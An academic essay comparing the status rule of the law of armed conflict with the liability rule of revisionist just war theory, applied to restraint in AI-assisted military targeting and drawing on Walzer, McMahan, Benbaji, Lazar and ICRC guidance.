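# Traditional and revisionist just war theory as specifications for military AI restraint

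## Whom does the law of war allow a soldier or a machine to attack?

Just war theory is the branch of ethics concerned with war, and it has two parts. *Jus ad bellum* governs when states may go to war, including whether they have a just cause, such as defence against an invasion. *Jus in bello* governs how people may fight once war has started, including whom soldiers may attack, what means they may use, and how much harm they may cause to bystanders. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), is the legal counterpart of *jus in bello*.

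A designer of military targeting software has to decide whom the system may target and on what ground it should hold fire. One stretch of drone footage may show a tank crew, a sleeping conscript, an army cook and a farmer with a rifle. Under the status rule, which is present law, a soldier may attack a person because that person is a combatant, or a civilian directly participating in hostilities, regardless of which side is in the right. Some moral philosophers defend the liability rule instead, under which a soldier may intentionally kill a person only if that person is individually liable. A person is liable if they have lost, through their own conduct, the moral right not to be killed for a given defensive purpose. A liable person need not deserve to die or have broken any law.

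The two rules differ most clearly over soldiers who resist an unprovoked invasion. The invaders may shoot them under the status rule but not under the liability rule, because people who defend their country against aggression have done nothing to forfeit their right to life. Traditional just war theorists, led by the American philosopher Michael Walzer, morally defend something close to the status rule. Revisionist just war theorists, led by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, believe the ordinary morality of defensive killing also applies in war, which leads them to the liability rule.

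### Where AI enters targeting

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, lists autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations among the military uses of AI in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a human to approve. Militaries have also begun to use language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, in the planning before a strike.

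On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It seems to have hit a wall while heading for a petrol station. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Ukraine has documented from a drone with this experimental targeting system. Both articles relay a single New York Times report, which draws on Ukrainian officials and specialists, so the claim about how much the software did on its own is Ukraine's finding about an enemy weapon.

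Decision support has a longer record. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha that involved Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for computer analysis of images and video. Three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press, about 300 metres from a compound that American special forces were raiding. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Two of the men died and the third lost an arm. The US military later rejected the survivor's claim. By Shabibi's account, a person decided to attack the vehicle after the software detected it, so the strike had full formal human approval.

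How effective that approval is depends partly on speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a September 2026 congressional hearing where witnesses warned that human sign-off may not give humans real control as AI shortens the time available to intervene. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal team on warfare, makes the same complaint, saying that armies now generate targets faster and strike them sooner, and that tired soldiers under stress tend to trust what the system gives them. Gault cites the Israeli military, which did not thoroughly vet the lists of people to kill in Gaza that its Lavender system produced.

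CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* covers a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that an Iran-linked adversary had used the company's language model, Claude, to try to target American naval forces. Anthropic had not built Claude as a weapon, so restraints on targeting may be needed in general-purpose products as well as in munitions.

States are still negotiating new rules for autonomous weapons, but as Gisel pointed out, existing humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, including new ones.

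### The status rule, article by article

The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, contains the fullest written version of the status rule. Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so the treaty does not bind two of the militaries just mentioned. This matters less because much of its content is also customary law, which arises from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. In *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), Nils Melzer, a legal adviser at the ICRC, treats the definition of a civilian and the main duties of precaution as customary law.

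Combatants are the first group that the law allows a soldier or a machine to attack. Under Article 43, the armed forces of a party to a conflict consist of all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. Their members, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants and have "the right to participate directly in hostilities". This right means that the enemy may hold a captured soldier as a prisoner of war but may not prosecute him for lawful acts of fighting. In regular armies, combatant status depends only on membership. Melzer says explicitly that regular soldiers do not become civilians because of their conduct or job, so cooks and clerks are combatants too. A soldier regains civilian protection by leaving active duty and returning to civilian life.

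Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. The targeting articles only implicitly permit killing soldiers. They protect civilians and certain other groups against attack, but do not list able-bodied combatants among those protected.

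Everyone who is not a combatant is a civilian, except inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. Under Article 50, an attacker who is in doubt about a person's status must presume that the person is a civilian. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article states how much doubt triggers the presumption. Melzer rejects the criminal-court standard as unsuitable for targeting and proposes the level of certainty that an attacker can reasonably reach given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Neither the articles nor Melzer's proposal gives a numerical confidence threshold that a programmer could use.

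Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Both the conduct condition and the time limit have caused problems.

Combatants can also gain protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapable of self-defence because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. The protection lapses if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. It covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. The rule therefore still binds a soldier who fails to look, and an army that uses a sensor too crude to detect raised hands when a better look was possible.

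Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts in this test, so an attacker who destroys a barracks with two hundred conscripts in it need not weigh their deaths against the advantage.

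Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If they learn that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians, they must call it off or put it on hold. They must give civilians effective advance warning where circumstances permit. Where several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

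### Civilians who fight, and wars against armed groups

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC held five expert meetings on the subject between 2003 and 2008, and Melzer's guidance, which came out of them, sets three tests, all of which an act must pass to count. First, the act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The second test, which decides most cases, is that the act must cause the harm in one causal step or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Third, the purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict to the detriment of another.

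| Person | Open to direct attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cook in a regular army | Yes | Member of the armed forces, whatever the job |
| Worker in a munitions factory | No | Builds up the capacity to do harm but does not inflict it |
| Civilian weapons scientist | No, though some experts had doubts about extreme cases such as wartime nuclear scientists | Research and design are indirect |
| Civilian driving ammunition to a firing position at the front | Yes, during the act | Integral part of ongoing combat |
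| Civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port | No, although the truck is a lawful target | Too remote from any specific operation |
| Lookout in an ambush | Yes, during the act | Integral part of the operation |
| Person assembling a roadside bomb in a workshop | No, though the experts were divided | More than one step from the harm |
| Civilian blocking infantry with his or her body in street fighting | Yes, during the act | Physical obstacle to the operation |
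| Civilian standing on a site to deter an air strike | No | Obstacle in law only |

*Examples from Melzer's guidance.*

Melzer applies the same reasoning to remotely piloted aircraft. The people who fly the aircraft, illuminate the target, collect the data and relay the orders all take a direct part in hostilities, although few of them cause any harm on their own. Marking targets and passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces also count as direct participation. This seems to imply that a civilian contractor who runs target-recognition software during a strike may lose protection from attack while doing so, but that the engineer who trained the software a year earlier keeps it.

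The law is harder to apply in wars against armed groups. Additional Protocol I deals with international conflicts, mostly wars between states. In a civil war or an insurgency, the law has no formal combatant status, mainly because states do not want to grant anyone the right to fight, according to the ICRC's online casebook. Yet if every insurgent counted as a civilian, each could be attacked only during particular hostile acts and would regain protection in between, while state soldiers would not.

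Melzer's solution is "continuous combat function". A person whose lasting role in an armed group involves preparing, executing or commanding hostile acts stops being a civilian and may be attacked for as long as the role lasts, even before their first hostile act. Uniforms or weapons can be evidence of the role, as can repeated participation that suggests more than occasional fighting. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and smugglers remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in hostilities. Israel's High Court of Justice had reached a similar practical result through different reasoning in 2006. It classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that a member who commits a chain of hostile acts may also be attacked during the rests between them.

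The guidance is not binding, and the ICRC acknowledges in its casebook that parts of it have proved controversial. Under the guidance, someone who only cooks for a rebel group is not a lawful target, although an army cook is. For armed groups, the rule now depends somewhat more on conduct and less on uniform, so a machine applying it needs information about what a person regularly does, which a single image rarely shows.

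### Does the law regulate the weapon or its use?

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that no machine can make these distinctions reliably and that using such weapons would therefore be unlawful. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) replies that they misunderstand the principle, which governs attacks. The people who plan and order attacks are responsible for complying with it. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so the law restricts where commanders may drop it.

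Wood supports the argument by going through the situations that critics call impossible. Most existing autonomous weapons attack equipment, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles or missiles that home in on radar. For these, distinction largely means recognising an object. In wars between uniformed armies, recognising a soldier mostly means recognising clothing. For surrender, Article 41 requires a clear expression of intent, and a machine can detect a dropped weapon and raised hands. For the wounded, the standard depends on what an attacker can reasonably know. An infantryman clearing a trench must notice what the pilot of a fast jet overhead cannot, and Wood would hold autonomous weapons to a standard that depends on their sensors and their distance from the fighting. Against fighters without uniforms, the machine should do what a careful soldier does and hold fire until someone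 takes a direct part in hostilities.

The article's central example is an enemy command post in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilian staff inside and an office block next door. Suppose proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A commander can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons moderately well. The drone will kill all the soldiers, but also three to five of the civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law permits the drone and, because Article 57 requires minimising civilian harm, forbids the bomb when the drone is available.

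The obvious reply is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect, whereas the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots, and Article 51 forbids making individual civilians the object of attack. Wood responds that a drone of this sort attacks nobody, because it is not an agent and only executes a process. On this view, the only attack is the commander's, and its object is the command post.

This is a persuasive reading of who bears legal responsibility, and it refutes the claim that distinction outlaws autonomous weapons as a class. But it relies heavily on the example of a command post, a building that the commander can attack as a military objective apart from the people inside. If the same drone is sent to roam a district in search of fighters, the people it selects are the only objects of attack, and its expected mistakes look much more like attacks on civilians. Wood allows that a system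 without limits on time and area could pose grave risks, and that some systems will be unacceptable for some tasks. The Protocol also addresses weapons themselves. Article 51(4) treats as indiscriminate any attack with a means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and Article 36 obliges states to review new weapons for legality. The duty to cancel an attack once its illegality becomes apparent is of little help if the drone has no communication link to its operators and its software cannot detect that anything has changed.

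Designers therefore cannot build the status rule entirely into the machine. Part of the rule is a recognition task, and the rest limits where, when and against what a commander may send the machine.

### No test of cause, and no duty to fire

Under these articles, whether a person may be attacked does not depend on whether the war is just. The preamble to Additional Protocol I rules out any adverse distinction based on the "causes espoused by or attributed to the Parties to the conflict". Article 43 defines armed forces by organisation and command, and it applies even where the enemy does not recognise the government or authority behind them. Under the preamble, nothing in the Protocol legitimises aggression. A government that starts an illegal war has still broken the law, but its infantry have the same rights as the defending infantry and may be attacked on the same terms.

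The one provision where the nature of a struggle matters is Article 1(4) of Additional Protocol I, which classifies wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. The cause only helps decide which body of rules applies. Once the Protocol is in force between the parties, it classifies people on both sides by the same criteria.

The status rule permits attacks but does not require them. The targeting articles contain many duties to refrain from attacking or to break off an attack, and no duty to attack anyone. Melzer goes further and argues that a person's lack of protection does not entitle others to kill them "without further considerations". On this view, force against a lawful target must not exceed what a legitimate military purpose requires. For example, a civilian who phones target locations to an enemy air force from a restaurant is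 probably taking a direct part in hostilities, but if the opposing side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest him instead of killing him.

This was the most contested part of the guidance. Some experts held that soldiers may use lethal force only where capture is impossible, while others denied that IHL contains any duty to capture. Nobody in the discussions claimed that soldiers must take extra risks to spare an enemy who is not protected from attack, or that they may kill one where there is manifestly no military need.

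Whichever group was right, the law permits more restraint than it requires. A state could build a system that spares sleeping conscripts, or one that requires every attack to pass both the status rule and the liability rule, without breaching any of these articles. But it could not replace the status rule with the liability rule. A civilian propagandist may bear more moral responsibility for an aggressive war than most of the soldiers fighting it, and a system that treated such responsibility as sufficient ground for a strike would attack someone whom Article 51 protects.

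## Why might killing by status be morally right?

The law permits an invading soldier to shoot a soldier who is defending his own country, but laws sometimes permit things that are morally wrong. Traditional just war theorists usually defend the status rule on moral grounds by arguing for the moral equality of combatants, the claim that soldiers on both sides have the same moral permission to kill each other, whatever their cause. Philosophers call soldiers whose side has a just cause "just combatants" and those whose side lacks one "unjust combatants". Most people accept that just combatants may shoot unjust ones, but a defender of moral equality also has to explain why unjust combatants may shoot back.

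### Soldiers as dangerous men

Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars* came out in 1977, the same year as Additional Protocol I. In an extract that the Open University reprints as *The moral equality of combatants* (Walzer, 1977), he describes soldiers who hate the enemy in the trenches but recognise on reflection that the men opposite are "poor sods, just like me". The leaders who started the war may be criminals. The soldiers did not choose it, and when they fight without freedom, "their war is not their crime". The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

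1. Everyone starts with a right not to be killed, and a legitimate act of war does not violate the rights of the people it targets.
2. A person can lose this right only through some act of their own.
3. Soldiers lose it by fighting, or by allowing the state to make them dangerous. Civilians keep it.
4. Soldiers on both sides become dangerous in the same way, and neither side's soldiers are responsible for the war.
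5. So soldiers on either side may kill enemy soldiers, and neither side may target civilians.

The argument also fits the ban on killing wounded or surrendering soldiers, since they no longer threaten anyone. Barry and Christie's *The Moral Equality of Combatants* explains how two soldiers can each be permitted to kill the other. Walzer gives soldiers a privilege, which means they do no wrong by killing, but nobody has a duty to let them succeed.

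Critics mostly attack the premise that becoming dangerous is enough to lose the right to life. Lazar's examples are the Allied troops who landed in Normandy and the Kurdish fighters who tried to rescue Yazidis from Islamic State. They were dangerous to the people they fought, but it is hard to see what they did to forfeit their right to life. *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (Benbaji 2008) describes a domestic case. A bank guard reaches for a gun to stop an armed thief, and the thief, who had not meant to kill anyone, shoots the guard to save his own life. The thief is a murderer even though the guard was a threat to him. McMahan compares unjust combatants to the thief.

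Yitzhak Benbaji, an Israeli philosopher who defends moral equality, thinks the comparison fails because the thief is to blame for the danger he is in, while many soldiers are not to blame for theirs. He imagines a government that sends a small unit to start an unjust war while the rest of its army is asleep in barracks. The sleeping soldiers knew nothing about the attack, and they joined the army when it was permissible to join. Benbaji believes that the victims of the attack may bomb the barracks, because the soldiers inside will presumably fight, and that the soldiers may defend themselves, because they did nothing to create the threat. On his account, a person can lose the right not to be attacked and still keep the right of self-defence. He extends this to a soldier who knows that the war is unjust but cannot stop it, and whose comrades and fellow citizens will suffer the counterattack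 whether or not he fights. Such a soldier may have no morally better option than fighting.

This supports moral equality for only some soldiers. Benbaji concedes that it does not cover soldiers who are to blame for the threat they pose, or those who pose no threat, yet the status rule makes both groups targets. Walzer's remarks about ignorance and lack of choice have a similar limit, because they mostly excuse killing rather than justify it. Someone who shoots an innocent person in an honest mistake deserves less blame, but the victim still had a right not to be shot. Barry and Christie also point out that Walzer does not apply his own view consistently. He sympathises with General Eisenhower, who refused to receive a captured German general merely because the man had taken part in Hitler's war.

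### Soldiers as parties to a bargain

Benbaji covers the remaining soldiers with a theory of agreement. He states it as four claims in *The moral power of soldiers to undertake the duty of obedience*, and he and Daniel Statman develop it at length in *War by Agreement* (Benbaji and Statman, 2019). In outline:

1. Before anyone knows which wars will come, all states and their citizens can expect to do better under symmetrical rules than under any feasible alternative.
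2. The symmetrical rules are fair, because nobody can tell in advance that they will favour one state over another.
3. Soldiers accept the rules by taking on the role of soldier.
4. People who accept fair and mutually beneficial rules give up whatever rights those rules require them to give up.
5. So soldiers on both sides have given up the right not to be killed by each other.

Benbaji and Statman use an example from driving to support the claim that rules can redistribute the right to life. A driver meets a sudden obstacle that will kill her unless she swerves into the oncoming lane, where she will kill another driver. She may not swerve. If the same two cars met in the Sahara, where there are no lanes or rules of the road, neither driver would have a prior claim to either side of the track, and Benbaji and Statman think that she would be permitted to swerve to save herself. The two cases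 differ only by a traffic convention, yet a driver who swerves on the road does something close to homicide, which is far worse than a traffic offence.

A convention has this power only if it is mutually beneficial and fair, and most people follow it. Slaves who promised obedience in return for fewer beatings would be better off, but the promise would not bind them, because the starting position is grossly unjust.

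The case for mutual benefit depends on predictions. Benbaji and Statman argue that states need obedient armies to deter aggressors. If soldiers could fight only in wars whose justice they had checked for themselves, a pilot ordered to carry out a justified pre-emptive strike could refuse to take off until somebody convinced her it was justified, and governments could no longer bluff. They also predict that if the rules allowed soldiers to kill only the side in the wrong, each army would see every enemy shot as a crime and retaliate. McMahan predicts instead that soldiers who felt bound to refuse unjust wars would prevent some of them. Benbaji and Statman answer that governments would use more propaganda. Both predictions are about a world that has never existed, and neither side has much evidence.

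A more basic objection to the premise that soldiers accept the rules is that conscripts and victims of aggression never agreed to anything. McMahan compares a soldier to someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night, accepting the risk of being mugged but not giving muggers permission. A Pole who enlisted in 1939 might have put on a uniform to draw German fire away from civilians, without meaning to permit the Germans to shoot him.

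Benbaji and Statman reply that anyone who takes on a role is bound by its terms, as in marriage, whatever they privately think. They say the same holds under coercion. A man who enters a boxing ring only because he needs money to save his child still cannot complain when his opponent hits him. Barry and Christie note that real boxers sign waivers, and touch gloves even before informal sparring. They suggest that aggression is more like attacking a man who is having a picnic in the ring with his family. They add that soldiers accept the rules under duress, since the alternative is war without limits rather than peace. Benbaji and Statman's reply seems adequate for a career officer, but much less so for someone whose government drafts him the week after an invasion.

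A further difficulty, and the most serious one according to Lazar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, is the killing of civilians. Almost every army kills some civilians as a side effect, and those deaths are permissible only if the attack achieves enough good to outweigh them. An aggressor's victory is not a good. Enlisting might count as consent for soldiers, but civilians do nothing comparable. Benbaji and Statman treat civilians as parties to the bargain as well, receiving near-complete immunity from deliberate attack in return for staying out of the fighting. It is hard to see how this bargain could bind a child who dies when an aggressor shells her city.

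The contract view is also narrower than the law because it holds that roles change people's rights only within basically decent states. Adolf Eichmann could not appeal to his job, and the soldiers of a thoroughly criminal regime would gain no right to kill. Benbaji and Statman argue that soldiers of a basically decent state have a right to kill, not merely an excuse, even when their side is unjust. They accept that the killing violates the dead defender's right to life, but they attribute the violation to the aggressor state, just as they would blame the state and not the executioner for the execution of an innocent prisoner. They still think an official who knows that an order will kill an innocent person ought to refuse it. A soldier may therefore have the right to fight and still have good moral reason not to use it.

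### Soldiers as members of a political body

A third family of defences starts from the fact that soldiers act together. The legal theorist Christopher Kutz (2004), in *The Difference Uniforms Make*, compares two men. One waits in a getaway car while his friends rob a liquor store, a shopkeeper kills one of the robbers, and a court convicts the driver of murder. The other, Sergeant Blue, is a volunteer in an army that invades a small neighbour for its oil. He shoots the guards at a refinery, and his captors sentence him to death for murder, until an official from their own foreign ministry points out that he is a prisoner of war whom they may not punish. Group membership makes the driver guilty of a killing he did not commit, and it shields the sergeant from punishment for killings that he did commit. Kutz's argument for the shield is, in short:

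1. War is violence between political groups, and soldiers fight as members of those groups.
2. When people join their wills in a political project, this changes how others should treat what each of them does for it.
3. So others should not punish a soldier for killings that would be murder if he had acted alone.

Kutz limits this protection to groups that are trying to create or restore a political order and have some internal organisation and success. Barry and Christie object that a goal can be both political and criminal, as the history of many regimes shows. If the project is wrong, joining it does not make a member's contribution right. Kutz can accept most of this, since he describes Blue's killings as unjustified and writes that the privilege to kill is "not a moral permission attaching to the individual soldier". His argument supports protecting soldiers from prosecution, which is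 less than moral equality requires.

Noam Zohar uses the collective differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who sought firmer foundations for traditional views such as moral equality, whereas Barry and Christie count him as a critic. The disagreement is understandable, because his argument supports killing by status in only one direction:

1. Most soldiers in an aggressor's army are morally innocent, and nobody may kill an innocent person in individual self-defence.
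2. War is also a confrontation between nations, and a nation may defend itself against a collective aggressor.
3. It can do so only by killing particular people, namely those whom the aggressor has marked as its fighters.
4. So defenders may kill the aggressor's soldiers without knowing whether each is guilty.

This would justify a defending army in attacking conscripts and cooks whom it could never show to be individually liable. It would not give the aggressor's soldiers the same permission. The philosopher Helen Frowe objects to the marking because she finds it odd that a group posing an unjust threat should be able to decide which of its own members its victims may kill. Barry and Christie add the case of a saboteur in the aggressor's army, who wears the marks of a fighter while working against the war. If his conduct exempts him, it is unclear why other soldiers' conduct should not count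 too.

### Rules for frightened people

The philosophers Henry Shue, Janina Dill and Jeremy Waldron do not try to show that unjust combatants have a right to kill. They ask which public rules would do most to limit the damage, given what people in war are like. Dill and Shue (2012), in *Limiting the Killing in War*, observe that Walzer and McMahan share an assumption, which is that the rules of war should follow from which individuals have kept or lost their rights. Dill and Shue give it up. The institutional argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, goes something like this:

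1. The laws of war should be those that best limit wrongful death in the long run, given how people will actually respond to them.
2. Soldiers and leaders almost always believe that their own side is in the right.
3. So unjust combatants would ignore a rule that told them to stop fighting, and both sides would abuse any extra permission to kill guilty civilians.
4. Soldiers can follow a rule against targeting civilians, states already broadly accept it, and armies can almost always win without breaking it.
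5. So the law should allow both sides to attack combatants and forbid both to target civilians.

Dill and Shue add that most soldiers will inevitably know nothing about the moral status of the people they meet on the battlefield. They would base the rules on military necessity, and they accept that no set of rules can make war fully morally justified.

Lazar (2017), in *Just War Theory*, imagines a society so violent that banning assault would weaken the law and raise the murder rate, so the only way to limit killings is to legalise every assault short of murder. People there should keep that law, but it would not make it morally permissible for them to beat someone up. Similarly, a soldier can agree that the status rule is the best available law and still ask whether he may morally shoot the defender in front of him.

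Institutionalists can fairly reply that they were answering a different question, which is how the law should be written given that flawed people will use it. They claim less than Walzer does, so their case is harder to refute. But they still need an independent account of which deaths are wrongful. If the aim were simply to minimise deaths, a law that licensed genocide would be acceptable whenever it lowered the total, so the aim has to be minimising *wrongful* deaths.

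David Estlund argues that if a state's procedures properly examine whether a war is just, a soldier would be wrong to substitute his own judgment, and obeying makes his part in the war permissible even if the war turns out to be unjust. Barry and Christie doubt that any government's decisions to go to war are that reliable. Everyone also agrees that soldiers must refuse an order to massacre prisoners, so the victims' rights at least sometimes override the duty to obey.

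### Lazar's case for sparing civilians

Lazar grants the revisionists a great deal. He agrees that just combatants do not lose their rights by being dangerous, and that much of the killing by unjust combatants is wrong. His worry is about where the liability rule leads. If slight responsibility for an unjust war makes someone liable, many taxpayers and voters become targets, and if only heavy responsibility counts, many soldiers do not. In his encyclopedia entry, which draws on his book *Sparing Civilians* (2015), he proposes a way out:

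1. Only a high degree of responsibility makes a person liable to be killed, so most civilians and many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable.
2. Killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers.
3. The less seriously wrong a killing is, the less good it has to achieve in order to be permissible as a lesser evil.
4. So soldiers may sometimes kill innocent soldiers in an ordinary war, but may not intentionally kill innocent civilians except in an extreme emergency.

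The argument depends almost entirely on showing that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, and Lazar gives several reasons to think it is. Attacks on civilians are often pointless, which shows a special contempt for the victims. When they serve a purpose, the attacker usually exploits the victims' suffering to pressure their government, as in a siege, whereas attackers mostly kill soldiers to remove the threat those soldiers pose. Attackers generally have less reason to think that a civilian is liable. Civilians are also more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves. Soldiers implicitly tell the enemy to stop fighting, or to fight them and leave the civilians alone. McMahan's Polish volunteer had this in mind. Lazar treats it as a limited waiver, which makes shooting the volunteer less bad than shooting a civilian but does not make it right.

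None of these reasons holds every time. The blockade of Germany, which may have killed half a million civilians, helped to end the First World War, so attacks on civilians can be effective. The Iraqi troops whom American forces destroyed on the "Highway of Death" in 1991 were practically defenceless. Lazar accepts such counterexamples and relies on the reasons in combination. This works well for comparing civilians with soldiers in general, but less well for individuals. A sleeping conscript is about as defenceless as a farmer, so the argument gives an attacker some reason to spare him, which the status rule leaves out.

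Lazar defends a moderate form of equality, in which unjust combatants can sometimes fight permissibly, for example to protect their comrades or fellow citizens, even though they wrong the just combatants they kill. He regards equal treatment in law as a reasonable approximation of the moral truth.

### Which defences say that the killing is right?

These defences give different verdicts when an invader lawfully kills a soldier who is defending his country.

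| Defence | Verdict on the killing |
|---|---|
| Walzer | The invader does the defender no wrong |
| Benbaji and Statman | The invader has a right to kill, if both states are basically decent, and the aggressor state is responsible for the wrong |
| Kutz | The killing is unjustified, but nobody should punish the invader for it |
| Zohar | The argument gives the invader no permission, though the defender may kill the invader |
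| Shue, Dill, Waldron | The killing may well be wrong, but the law should permit it |
| Lazar | The invader wrongs the defender, though the killing is sometimes a permissible lesser evil |

Only Walzer and the contract theorists claim that a lawful strike on a soldier does him no wrong, which is what most people would expect a moral defence of the status rule to show. A designer who relies on either position can say this holds even after learning that the soldier is defending his country against aggression, though both positions are weakest in that case.

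A designer who relies on the institutional argument can claim only that the status rule prevents more wrongful deaths than any other rule people would follow. That claim depends on facts about those people, including their fear, ignorance and confidence in their own side. The argument also leaves open whether a particular lawful strike is wrong, so it does not justify ignoring evidence that the target has done nothing to deserve attack.

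## Why do revisionists judge each person separately?

Revisionists think that a soldier needs the same kind of reason to kill someone in war as anybody would need in peacetime, and that this reason usually has to be something the person has done. Jeff McMahan has argued for this since the 1990s, most fully in his book *Killing in War* (2009). His argument against the moral equality of combatants runs roughly as follows:

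1. The same moral rules govern killing in war and in the rest of life.
2. In the rest of life, a person loses the right not to be killed only by being responsible for a threat of unjustified harm to someone else.
3. Soldiers who fight for a just cause by proper means are not responsible for any such threat.
4. So these soldiers keep their right not to be killed.
5. So unjust combatants generally may not kill them, even where the law allows it.

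### One morality for war and peace

McMahan, in *Laws of War*, defends the first premise by asking what could make war special. War seems to differ from other violence only in scale and complexity. If it had a separate morality, we would have to settle whether a war was in progress before we could tell a permissible killing from a murder. That makes sense in law but is hard to believe about morality. Collectivists such as Kutz reply that people who act together politically may be permitted to do things that they would not be permitted to do alone. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy", because people would be giving themselves permission to harm outsiders simply by forming a state. He also asks why the permission would cover soldiers but not the leaders who start the war. These arguments leave the burden of explanation with those who think war is special, though they don't prove that it isn't.

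The second premise rests on cases like the thief who shoots the bank guard. In McMahan's main example, which Barry and Christie retell, a murderer who kills a police officer to stop her from shooting him is responsible for one more wrongful death. In *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, McMahan traces the opposite view about soldiers partly to the word "innocent". It comes from the Latin for people who do no harm, so writers on war apply it to civilians. But it can also mean people who have done nothing to lose their rights, and a soldier who defends his country is innocent in that sense.

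If that is right, an invading army cannot satisfy the ordinary rules of *jus in bello*. Those rules require it to attack only legitimate targets, and the defending soldiers are not legitimate targets. The conclusion holds only "generally" because just combatants can lose their protection by fighting wrongfully. If defenders are about to massacre civilians, for example, the invaders may shoot them to prevent it.

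McMahan allows that two innocent fighters can each be permitted to kill the other. Roman gladiators often faced execution if they refused to fight, while the winner would live. Both had better prospects if they fought, so the survivor wronged nobody, and the blame fell on the people who forced them into the arena. Wars are almost never like this, because armies rarely threaten to kill all their own soldiers for refusing. Unlike a gladiator's victory, an invader's victory also has further victims, because it helps to subdue a country. McMahan makes the same point against the idea that soldiers consent to be attacked. Even if a defending soldier agreed to let the invaders shoot him, the people he was protecting did not agree.

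Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, finds this case against moral equality persuasive but has doubts about the theory of liability that McMahan offers instead.

### What liability means

Suppose a bank robber is about to shoot a clerk, and a guard can save her only by shooting him first. The robber is liable to be killed, so the guard does not wrong him.

Being liable to be killed is different from deserving to die. If the robber has already dropped his gun, he may deserve a long prison sentence, but he is no longer liable to be killed, because shooting him would protect nobody. McMahan treats giving people what they deserve as an end in itself, whereas a person is liable to harm only if the harm serves a further purpose, such as preventing an injustice or compensating a victim. Liability also depends on whether someone more responsible could bear the harm instead.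 If the guard could save the clerk just as surely by shooting the gang leader who planned the robbery, the robber might not be liable.

Liability need not involve blame either. Suppose a gunsmith legally sold the robber his gun and had no reason to suspect him. On McMahan's view, which Lazar explains with a similar example, the gunsmith is blameless but bears a little responsibility for the threat, because she chose to sell weapons knowing that buyers sometimes misuse them. Lazar points out the awkward consequence that McMahan's theory would seem to permit the victim to use the gunsmith as a shield if that were the only way to survive.

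Even a liable person may be harmed only so much, a limit McMahan calls narrow proportionality. The less responsible someone is for a threat, the less harm others may do to him to stop it. If the robber is acting out of greed, the guard may shoot him to be certain of stopping him. If a gang has threatened to kill the robber's children unless he robs the bank, the guard may have to tackle him instead and accept some bruises himself, though probably not a serious injury.

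Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable. If the bullet might pass through the robber and hit a customer, the guard has to weigh the danger to the customer against the clerk's life. In rare cases, a person may intentionally kill someone who is not liable because the alternative is far worse, which philosophers call a lesser-evil justification. If the guard could stop the robber from blowing up a crowded building only by killing a hostage, the hostage would still have a right to life, and the guard would be overriding it. According to Lazar, McMahan regards the right against intentional killing as almost absolute, so the good at stake would have to be enormous.

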